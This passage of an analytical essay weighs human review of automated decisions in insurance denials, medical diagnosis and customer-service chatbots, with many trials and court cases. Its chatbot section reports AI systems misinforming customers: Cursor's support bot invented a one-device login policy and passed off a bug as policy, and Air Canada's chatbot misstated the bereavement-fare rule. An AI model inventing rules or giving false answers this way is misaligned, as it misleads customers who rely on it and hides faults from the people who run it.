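The plaintiffs also claim that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Rogin, reporting for PBS, gives the same share for more than 49 million denials in 2021. The complaint takes the figure from a study of marketplace plans, which people buy under the Affordable Care Act. The rate for prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage was about 60 times as high. Cigna expected patients to appeal 5% of PXDX denials. At any of these rates, an insurer can save money by refusing care that it ought to cover, because most of the patients it refuses won't appeal.

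### AI review in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorisation. Potter puts the number of reviews in 2023 at fewer than 400,000, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Patients there now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies handle the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI.

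Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage them to order care that patients do not need. Yaver (2026) acknowledges this argument for the trial in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* but criticises the programme. Federal officials told KFF Health News that prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

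Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes two safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But the companies' pay depends on requests that do not lead to a paid claim, so the second safeguard works only if patients appeal. If a company wrongly refused 1,000 requests, and patients appealed 12% of them, as in Medicare Advantage, and won every time, the company would lose its payment for 120 cases and could keep it for the other 880.

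Problems arose despite the required review. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued to obtain records of the trial. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for EFF that the first thousand or so pages show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait.

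We can't tell from the number of denials how many were wrong, but CMS could find out by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample. Delay is a separate problem. A clinician has to approve a denial, but a patient can go without treatment while a request sits in a backlog, even though no one decided they should. Similarly, the benefits software paused Anna's payment before a reviewer had seen her file.

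### Would a required signature have helped?

Several states have passed laws that allow only clinicians to make these denials. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of other patients. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgement.

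Requiring only a clinician's signature would not have changed any of the cases described here. Doctors signed Cigna's denials. When Lokken lost his coverage, federal rules already required a physician or other suitable professional to review medical-necessity denials in Medicare Advantage, and UnitedHealth maintains that its physicians made all such decisions. WISeR has required a clinician's review from the start.

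The duty to consider the patient's history could have made a difference at Cigna, because its doctors could not have met it in 1.2 seconds if former employees described PXDX accurately. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying even with the state's existing law. Real review might also have led Cigna to pay many of the bills, because 300,000 individual reviews at $200 each would have cost $60 million. Patients would have gained, but so would anyone who billed for a useless test, and premiums would have risen to cover the cost.

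California's law would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived there. Federal standards override state law for Medicare Advantage plans, except on licensing and solvency, under the same clause that led Tunheim to dismiss most of the claims. State insurance laws also have little force over the many large employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan.

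A rule about who signs a denial also doesn't remove the pressure on the staff who handle the case first. If a coordinator's job depends on keeping stays close to the prediction, the coordinator may refer a patient to a medical director too early, or describe the case in a way that favours discharge. A regulator could check for this by having independent clinicians read the same patients' full records without seeing the prediction, then comparing how often they and the coordinators approve stays beyond the predicted date.

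## Diagnosis and treatment with and without a clinician's check

Software that helps doctors find disease has been tested more rigorously than the software insurers use when they deny coverage. In some trials, researchers randomly assigned patients to be examined with or without the diagnostic software, then counted the diseases that doctors found and missed. The results depend on the task and on how much of it a clinician still does.

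### One patient, four arrangements

Suppose Ingrid, who is 56 and feels well, has a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. It shows a small tumour, which the software fails to detect. Hospitals could use the software in four ways:

| Arrangement | What happens to Ingrid's mammogram | How someone could catch the miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | A radiologist and the software both read it, and radiologists discuss it if either flags it | The radiologist sees the tumour |
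| AI that sorts cases | The software gives it a low score, so one radiologist reads it instead of two | The one remaining radiologist sees the tumour |
| AI that acts unless overridden | The software prepares an all-clear letter, which goes out that evening unless a radiologist stops it | A radiologist happens to open the image in time |
| AI that decides alone | The all-clear letter goes out at once | Ingrid finds a lump, her next screening shows the tumour, or an auditor rereads the image |

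A human stays in the loop when AI serves as a second reader, or when it sorts images and a radiologist still looks at every one. If the software acts unless the radiologist overrides it, the radiologist is only on the loop. The difference matters most when everyone is busy. A backlog delays Ingrid's letter if a radiologist has to approve it, but if the letter goes out unless somebody objects, a backlog means that nobody checks it.

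Letting a system act unless someone overrides it suits treatments that need constant small adjustments. Some insulin pumps change the dose every few minutes based on a glucose sensor, too often for a doctor to approve each change. The wearer can take over, and can catch a faulty sensor with an independent finger-prick blood test.

False alarms are easier to catch than misses. If the software wrongly flags a healthy breast, doctors will take more images and perhaps a tissue sample before treating the woman, so the error will probably come to light even if the software made the first decision alone. If the software misses a cancer, the woman's result is clear and doctors don't order the further tests that could reveal the error.

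### Breast screening in Sweden

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, this means that radiologists, who are in short supply, interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Using AI to sort the mammograms could save much of this work.

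The best evidence on sorting comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with AI support. The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas, so the trial combined sorting with a form of second reading.

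The most important outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there isn't one. Ingrid's tumour would become one if she found a lump next spring. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the earlier ones on detection:

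| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, a very good result for AI support, but the results do not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be a substantial reduction or a modest increase. The researchers narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as they had set out to do.

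Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some might have been much harder to treat if found later, and others might never have caused trouble, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis. Encouragingly, the AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 versus 89) or at least stage T2, which generally means larger than two centimetres (38 versus 48).

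At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so it supports using fewer radiologists per image, but not removing them entirely. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the software version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. If nobody had read the lower-scoring images, the older version would have missed about one in eight of those cancers and the newer one about one in fifteen. However, both versions also gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which the original screening had missed.

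These gains and losses might roughly cancel out. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, radiologists and software read the same mammograms from nearly 55,000 women. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the AI worked alone only in the first reading. Radiologists then met to review the mammograms it flagged, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

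AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports concerns that the radiologists in that conference agreed with the software's flags too often when they were wrong and too seldom when they were right. If so, the trial may understate what the software could contribute.

Sorting studies often report the share of negative results that were correct, which can be misleading when a disease is rare. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes software that classed 58.2% of standard digital mammograms as low risk. Its negative results were correct 99.8% or 99.9% of the time, depending on the threshold, compared with 99.9% for radiologists. But only about 8 women in 1,000 in MASAI's AI group had a cancer that doctors found at screening or soon afterwards, so clearing every woman without examining her scan would have been correct about 99.2% of the time. A drop from 99.9% to 99.8% could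 also mean twice as many missed cancers among the women cleared.

Second reading works well in some other visual tasks. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors performed colonoscopies with or without software that marked suspicious areas during the procedure. With the software, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. Most of the additional growths were small, and the trial did not measure how many patients later developed cancer. There is some evidence that doctors who get used to such help become worse at finding adenomas without it.

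### When radiologists overrule the software

A study at Northwell Health, a hospital system in New York, examined disagreements between radiologists and software checking scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that kills more than 30% of untreated patients. RT, a magazine for respiratory therapists, reports that the researchers collected 32,501 scans over 18 months. The radiologists had the software's results and agreed with them 97.8% of the time. Specialists in chest imaging then reviewed the disagreements and judged the radiologists right in 88.7% of them and the software right in 11.3%.

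These percentages imply about 715 disagreements. The radiologist corrected a wrong output in about 634 of them and changed a right one in about 81, so review removed nearly eight errors for each one it added. The corrections included 483 clots that the software had missed, or 15% of all confirmed cases.

The radiologists did so well partly because they rarely changed a correct output, with a false-overturn rate of only about 0.25%. The software's known errors affected about 2% of scans, so by the earlier formula, review would have been worthwhile even if radiologists had caught just 13% of them. Their catch rate is unknown because the specialists judged only the disagreements, so a clot that both the software and the radiologist missed would have counted as a correct agreement. The reported sensitivity of 99.2% for radiologists with AI is probably too high for the same reason.

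Another study of the same disease favours the software. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, researchers ran an AI system on scans of 3,316 patients and compared its results with the radiologists' reports. Two experts, with a third if necessary, settled the disagreements:

| | Radiologists' reports | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot who were missed, out of 717 | 60 (8.4%) | 23 (3.2%) |
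| False alarms | 9 | 2 |

The software was right in roughly 70 of its 95 disagreements with radiologists. If the radiologists had overruled it every time, they would have added far more errors than they removed.

The two studies can both be right. The software at Northwell missed 15% of confirmed clots, about five times the share in the other study. Northwell's radiologists had the software's flags, so the study does not show how many clots they would have missed on their own. In the other study, 46 of the 60 missed clots were in the smallest branches of the lung's arteries, where the benefit of treatment is less certain. A hospital cannot assume either result will hold for its own software and staff.

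Radiologists may also change how they use the software over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system who read 117,063 scans for lung clots. When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert. Radiologists rejected 30% of these findings in the first year but only 12% in the second.

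They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have begun to rely on it too much (automation bias). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot yet tell which, since both would produce the same fall. Doctors also have a legal reason to go along with the software, since those who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

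Individual radiologists varied widely around the average. Some rejected half of the software's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them, so whether a patient's alert led to a diagnosis could depend on who was working that day. Radiologists who hovered over a moderate share of the alerts to examine them agreed with the software most often (91%), compared with 81% both for those who rarely looked at the alerts and for those who looked most. Those who rarely looked may have been ignoring the software, and those who looked most may have been checking it carefully, but a hospital that monitored only the rate of agreement could not tell them apart.

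Death rates stayed about the same after the software arrived, while monthly scans per radiologist nearly doubled. This is mildly reassuring, but the software would have changed the diagnosis for only a small share of patients. It could therefore have helped or harmed some of them without noticeably affecting the overall death rate.

### Software that decides alone

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams. Software can now read retinal photographs in an ordinary clinic and decide, without a specialist looking at them, whether a patient needs further care. Sánchez describes the main trial, which had 900 participants. The software correctly identified 87.2% of those who had the disease and 90.7% of those who did not. These results met the targets agreed in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration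 (FDA).

Suppose 1,000 people use this software and 200 of them have the disease. It refers 174 of the 200 to a specialist, along with 74 people who don't have it. The specialist will catch those 74 errors. But the software clears the other 26 people who have the disease, and nobody examines them until their next screening, unless their sight gets worse first.

So even here, a clinician checks one kind of decision, much as a person reviews the British benefit advances that the model flags before anyone refuses them. In both cases the organisation saves work by letting the software clear people alone, but a wrong clearance harms the patient, whereas it benefits the claimant. Accepting that risk is still reasonable if patients would otherwise not be examined at all, as often happens when they live far from a specialist or never make an appointment. The 26 misses are harder to justify if the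 patients would otherwise have seen a good specialist.

Utah has gone further by letting software make a treatment decision. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a chatbot that renews prescriptions there without a doctor. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, calls Utah the first American state to allow this. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws do not technically permit AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, explains that the aim is to relieve a severe shortage of clinicians. Utah's medical board wants the state to halt the pilot.

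The software renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, which is much safer than choosing a new drug. The plan at the start of the pilot was also to exclude drugs with a high risk of abuse and have doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software handled that class by itself.

Reviewing 250 cases would expose a common fault but would probably miss a rare one. If the doctors found no errors at all, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. A dangerous mistake that affects one renewal in 1,000 would have a 78% chance of being missed. The state would need to keep checking a sample of later renewals, looking at what happened to the patients as well as whether a doctor agreed with the software.

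Most prescription renewals are easy because nothing has changed, but they can be dangerous when something has. Suppose a woman takes a common blood pressure drug that can harm a fetus, and she has recently become pregnant. If she does not mention it and her records do not show it, the software may renew the drug. A doctor who clicks through forty renewals at the end of the day would probably do the same, so a required signature would add little protection. A doctor who sees her in person, or a pharmacist who asks whether she is pregnant, could prevent the harm. But patients can also be harmed if they run out of pills while waiting for an appointment, and a fair comparison would include that risk.

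### The case for letting the machine decide

The strongest evidence against a mandatory check comes from diagnosis, where some AI systems now do much better than the doctors who would be checking them. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its system MAI-DxO, which it announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

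| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would be largely the same. MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and another who vetoes expensive tests of little value.

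If a hospital required a general physician to approve each of the system's diagnoses in the complex cases, physicians who always substituted their own diagnosis would reduce accuracy from 83% to 36%. Physicians who overrode the system less often could also reduce accuracy, because it is wrong in only 17% of these cases. To break even, they would have to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to change a right one. If they changed 10% of the right diagnoses, for example, they would have to correct almost half of the wrong ones. That would be difficult, because they would have to find the right diagnosis as well as notice the error.

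Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good system. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors reasoned through written cases and scored 76% with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 74% without it. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. This is only one trial of an old model, but it fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and AI together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone.

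Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested o1, another OpenAI model that is now old, on real cases that the hospital's emergency department had already treated. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), they compared diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission, and the model matched and often outperformed the doctors. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) suggests that such models may be most useful for second opinions early in a patient's care, when doctors have little information, but advises using them only alongside clinicians until prospective studies confirm the results.

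### What a clinician can still add

Defenders of a mandatory check can fairly object to the choice of doctors in Microsoft's study. Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that these doctors were generalists working individually, whereas hospitals would normally send such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The study does not show that the system would beat a good specialist team. But many patients have no specialist team nearby, and for them a generalist may be the realistic alternative.

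In the 2025 version of the simulation, if somebody ordered a test that the original case did not mention, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result. These results could have given away the answer, since the gatekeeper had the diagnosis in its file. Nori and colleagues therefore had physicians review 508 of its responses. The physicians flagged eight as potentially problematic but concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. A larger problem is that journals publish cases because they are unusual and have a definite answer. Many real patients have nothing seriously wrong, and looking hard for a rare disease can harm them. The gap was smaller but still large in the more typical emergency cases, at 33 percentage points instead of 47.

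Success in tests has not always changed practice. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that can detect pneumonia on X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Nearly a decade later, hospitals still employ radiologists. Laws, insurers and radiologists' many other duties could also explain this, so it alone does not prove that radiologists are needed to catch the software's errors.

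Missing information is a stronger reason to involve a clinician. The gatekeeper answered questions in accurate clinical language, but real patients forget, misunderstand and sometimes lie. In the Boston study, the model worked from what hospital staff had chosen to write down after talking to the patient. Suppose a nurse records that a man takes no blood thinners when he does. As with the wages in Anna's file, a doctor who reads only the record will miss the error, but one who asks the man again or looks in his bag of medicines can discover it.

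This reply supports having somebody gather evidence from the patient, which is a different check from the one many rules require. That person need not have the power to overrule the diagnosis. A nurse could correct the medication list and run the software again, which Chiodo and colleagues would call involved interaction. Requiring a doctor to sign the output would do much less, particularly since experiments have found that deliberately wrong AI advice can mislead even trained physicians.

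Patients also need somebody to follow up. A correct diagnosis does Ingrid no good if nobody arranges her biopsy, tells her the result and notices when a treatment is not working. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, the physician Robert Wachter (2026) makes a broader version of this point as part of a debate about an article in the medical journal *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, and Vinod and Neal Khosla on autonomous AI and the future role of physicians. Wachter agrees that AI will eventually be able to make sense of messy, real-world cases, which many people thought only humans would be able to do. But he thinks the article neglects what physicians do beyond diagnosing and choosing treatments, and that patients will continue to value those things.

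Wachter may well be right, but one can agree and still oppose mandatory approval. Doctors could spend more time with patients if they did not have to confirm thousands of outputs that were almost always correct. The disagreement is partly about whether patients would get that time or hospitals would employ fewer doctors.

Microsoft plans to test its MAI-DxO system on patients at Beth Israel Deaconess but has not announced a start date. Patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. This should show how well the system performs with real patients' answers. To find out whether a clinician's check helps, researchers would also need to let some physicians overrule the system and compare patients' outcomes with and without that check.

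### A sepsis model that failed quietly

Software may also perform worse on patients who differ from those in its training data. A well-known example is the early sepsis model from Epic, a company that supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and quick treatment can save the patient. The model calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from hospital records and alerted staff if it was high. It was a conventional statistical model, much simpler than today's diagnostic systems.

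Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it. Sánchez reports the main result as an area under the curve of 0.63, which means the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than one who did not 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

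The model only raised alerts, and clinicians always decided whom to treat. They could dismiss false alerts, but when the model missed a patient, they had no alert to review. Doctors and nurses recognised many of these patients themselves, which made the model's failures harder to notice. The model also used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so an alert could come after a doctor had already suspected an infection.

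Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 that relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. The old model's performance is therefore poor evidence of how well the current one works. Local training should reduce the mismatch between the patients the model was trained on and the patients it is used on, but it can't guarantee that the model will keep working as a hospital's patients, treatments and record-keeping change.

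A hospital can look for this kind of failure by comparing past risk scores with records of which patients developed sepsis, including those who triggered no alert. A large hospital treats enough cases to do this every few months, and the comparison doesn't require anyone to approve individual alerts.

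## Customer service: chatbots that answer and act without staff

A company may never find out that its chatbot gave a wrong answer. Customers who believe the answer have no reason to complain, and many of those who doubt it give up. Errors are easier to trace when a hospital's sepsis model misses patients, because their records eventually show who had sepsis.

### From a question to an action

Suppose Leila writes to the chatbot of an online furniture shop: "The second lamp is broken, please cancel it." A typical service would handle her message in four steps:

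1. Software searches the shop's documents for passages that resemble the message, such as part of the returns policy, and looks up Leila's orders.
2. A language model receives the message, the passages and the orders, and writes a reply.
3. The reply may promise Leila something. If the shop has connected the chatbot to its other systems, the chatbot may also refund the lamp, cancel an order or close her account.
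4. The conversation ends, or the software passes it to an employee with authority to decide the case (escalation).

If nobody looks at the case before the third step, the decision is fully automated. Even a plain answer can have the effect of a decision. If the chatbot wrongly replies that Leila is too late to return the lamp, she will probably keep it.

Errors can enter at every step. If the shop shortened its returns period from 60 days to 30 but left the old page online, the model may correctly quote a rule that no longer applies. The outdated page is a form of corrupt data. If the documents don't mention broken lamps, the model may invent a plausible rule.

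The chatbot may also misread the request. "The second lamp" could mean the second lamp in one order or the lamp in Leila's second order. A shop can easily correct a refund for the wrong lamp, but if the chatbot closes Leila's account instead, she may lose her gift credit. The shop can protect her without involving an employee by having the chatbot ask her to confirm before it closes the account, then keeping the account recoverable for a month.

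Distress is harder to handle. Suppose a man asks his electricity supplier how to pay a bill in instalments and mentions that his son uses a breathing machine at home. A chatbot could answer his question correctly and still leave the family at risk of losing power.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

On November 11, 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that customers could not apply after they had travelled.

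Moffatt paid full price, 1,640.36 Canadian dollars, for flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. Moffatt applied for the reduction the day before the flight home, and the airline refused.

On the day of the death, Moffatt also spoke by telephone to a human representative, who said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed applying for it later, and Moffatt had little reason to ask, because the chatbot seemed to have already answered that question.

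In February 2023 Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the reply. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still would not pay, so Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot.

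The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada's third defence relied on its contract terms, but it did not give the tribunal a copy.

Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. Press reports often give the figure as $880, which is the amount Moffatt claimed. Rivers also made two $10 addition errors in the airline's favour, so by his own figures the damages should have been $670.88.

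This small-claims decision does not bind other courts. The cause of the error is also unknown, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may have been repeating text that an employee had written.

### Cursor's invented login policy

A clearer example of an invented rule comes from Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers. In April 2025, some customers found that switching between devices logged them out. Those who asked about the problem received emails from "Sam". Fortune reports that Sam called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new policy. According to eWeek, one email described a limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

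No such policy existed, and Sam was a chatbot. Customers shared their experiences on Reddit and Hacker News, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then wrote on Reddit that the answer was wrong. He apologised and blamed the logouts on a bug in how the software managed sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

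Air Canada's customers could have found the right rule by following a link, but the rule Cursor's chatbot gave did not exist, and failing to find a "new" policy on the website would not have proved that it was false. The answer also hid a bug. Companies learn about bugs partly from support requests, so a chatbot that presents a bug as a policy may delay the repair.

Cursor's customers discovered the mistake quickly because many programmers discuss their tools in public. If a water company's chatbot invented a fee, each household might pay it without hearing from the others.

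A program could have compared Sam's reply with the company's documents and blocked it because none of them mentioned a device limit. The same check would not catch an answer based on an outdated returns policy, because the document would support the answer. To prevent that error, someone has to keep the documents up to date.

### What makes a chatbot hand over to a person

Companies can use several triggers for escalation, and each one misses some cases:

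| Trigger | How it works | A case it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Software passes on any answer that scores below a threshold | An accurate quotation from an outdated page |
| Topic | Messages about subjects such as death or fraud go to staff | A breathing machine mentioned in a question about a bill |
| Amount at stake | Staff must approve refunds above a limit | A promise to pay later |
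| Customer's request | The customer presses a button or asks for a person | A customer who believes a wrong answer |

A confidence score may be the model's own rating of its answer or a measure of how well the answer matches the documents. Either score can be high when the chatbot quotes an outdated page, so this trigger misses high-scoring errors, as it would have with the eye-scan software. Raising the threshold would give staff far more work without catching many of these errors.

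The topic trigger has a similar weakness if the chatbot decides what a message is about. If it classifies a plea for help as a routine billing question, it will give the wrong kind of answer and also fail to transfer the customer to a person. In both cases, the same misunderstanding causes the error and prevents the escalation.

Triggers that don't depend on the chatbot's judgement avoid this problem. A button on the page can connect the customer directly to staff, and a payment system can read the size of a refund from the order instead of the conversation. Staff can also read a random sample of finished conversations, including those nobody complained about.

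A company can also design its chatbot to pass customers to human staff quickly. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the chatbot of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, in 2024. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, quotes him as saying that it "recites exact docs and passes me on to human support fast". Orosz found this underwhelming but praised the chatbot for not making things up. Sam might have done less harm if it had been limited in the same way.

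### A refund limit

The amount at stake is the easiest trigger to work out. Suppose a shop's chatbot is wrong about 3% of the refunds it wants to pay. An employee needs ten minutes to check one, which costs the shop $5, and catches 80% of the wrong ones. Checking a refund of A dollars then saves the shop an average of:

0.03 × 0.80 × A = 0.024A

This is more than $5 if A is above about $208, so the shop might require staff approval for refunds over $200. If the chatbot were wrong only 1% of the time, the break-even point would rise to $625.

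A fault that affects many small refunds could still be expensive. If the chatbot wrongly paid 5,000 refunds of $40, the shop would lose $200,000 without any refund reaching the limit. The shop could prevent this with a second limit on the total the chatbot can pay out in a day. It should also add up each customer's refunds, or someone could claim $450 in three parts.

This limit protects the shop but not its customers. If the chatbot wrongly refuses Leila a $450 refund, it makes no payment, so no employee sees the case. The shop could also send refusals of large refunds to staff, but it has less financial reason to, because it keeps the $450 if Leila doesn't complain, though it may lose her as a customer. Health insurers have a similar incentive when few patients appeal.

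A limit on payments would not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot either, because it told Moffatt about a refund but did not pay one. A company could have a person approve replies that promise money before they are sent. For small amounts, honouring the chatbot's mistakes might be cheaper than reviewing its replies.

### Companies that cut staff and changed course

Klarna introduced its chatbot in February 2024. According to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*, the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, which Klarna equated to the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna's workforce fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025, mainly because it did not replace people who left.

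In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a human. But the change was small at first. Ivanova reports that the new scheme had two freelance agents, and a spokesperson said Klarna was "still AI-first".

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a bot that answers phone calls. The bank estimated that the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The bank reversed the plan under pressure from a union.

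The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* reports instead that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

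Even the bank's own figure seems too small to explain the cuts. If each call took an employee ten minutes, 2,000 calls would occupy about nine full-time staff. The average call would have had to take about 50 minutes to account for all 45 jobs. The bank may have had other reasons for thinking it needed fewer people, but it has since said that the jobs were not redundant.

Neither reversal proves that the technology gave customers worse answers. Commonwealth Bank misjudged how many staff it needed, and Siemiatkowski's remark about quality is an executive's opinion rather than a measurement.

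### How well the chatbots perform

Klarna also has the most detailed figures in favour of chatbots. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reports that by November 2025 Klarna estimated its chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The company said that the chatbot handled two-thirds of enquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had reduced repeat issues by 25%. It described customer satisfaction with the chatbot as "on-par" with that for human agents.

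The saving is plausible. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million in a year, but its active users increased by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. Other changes at the company could have contributed to this fall.

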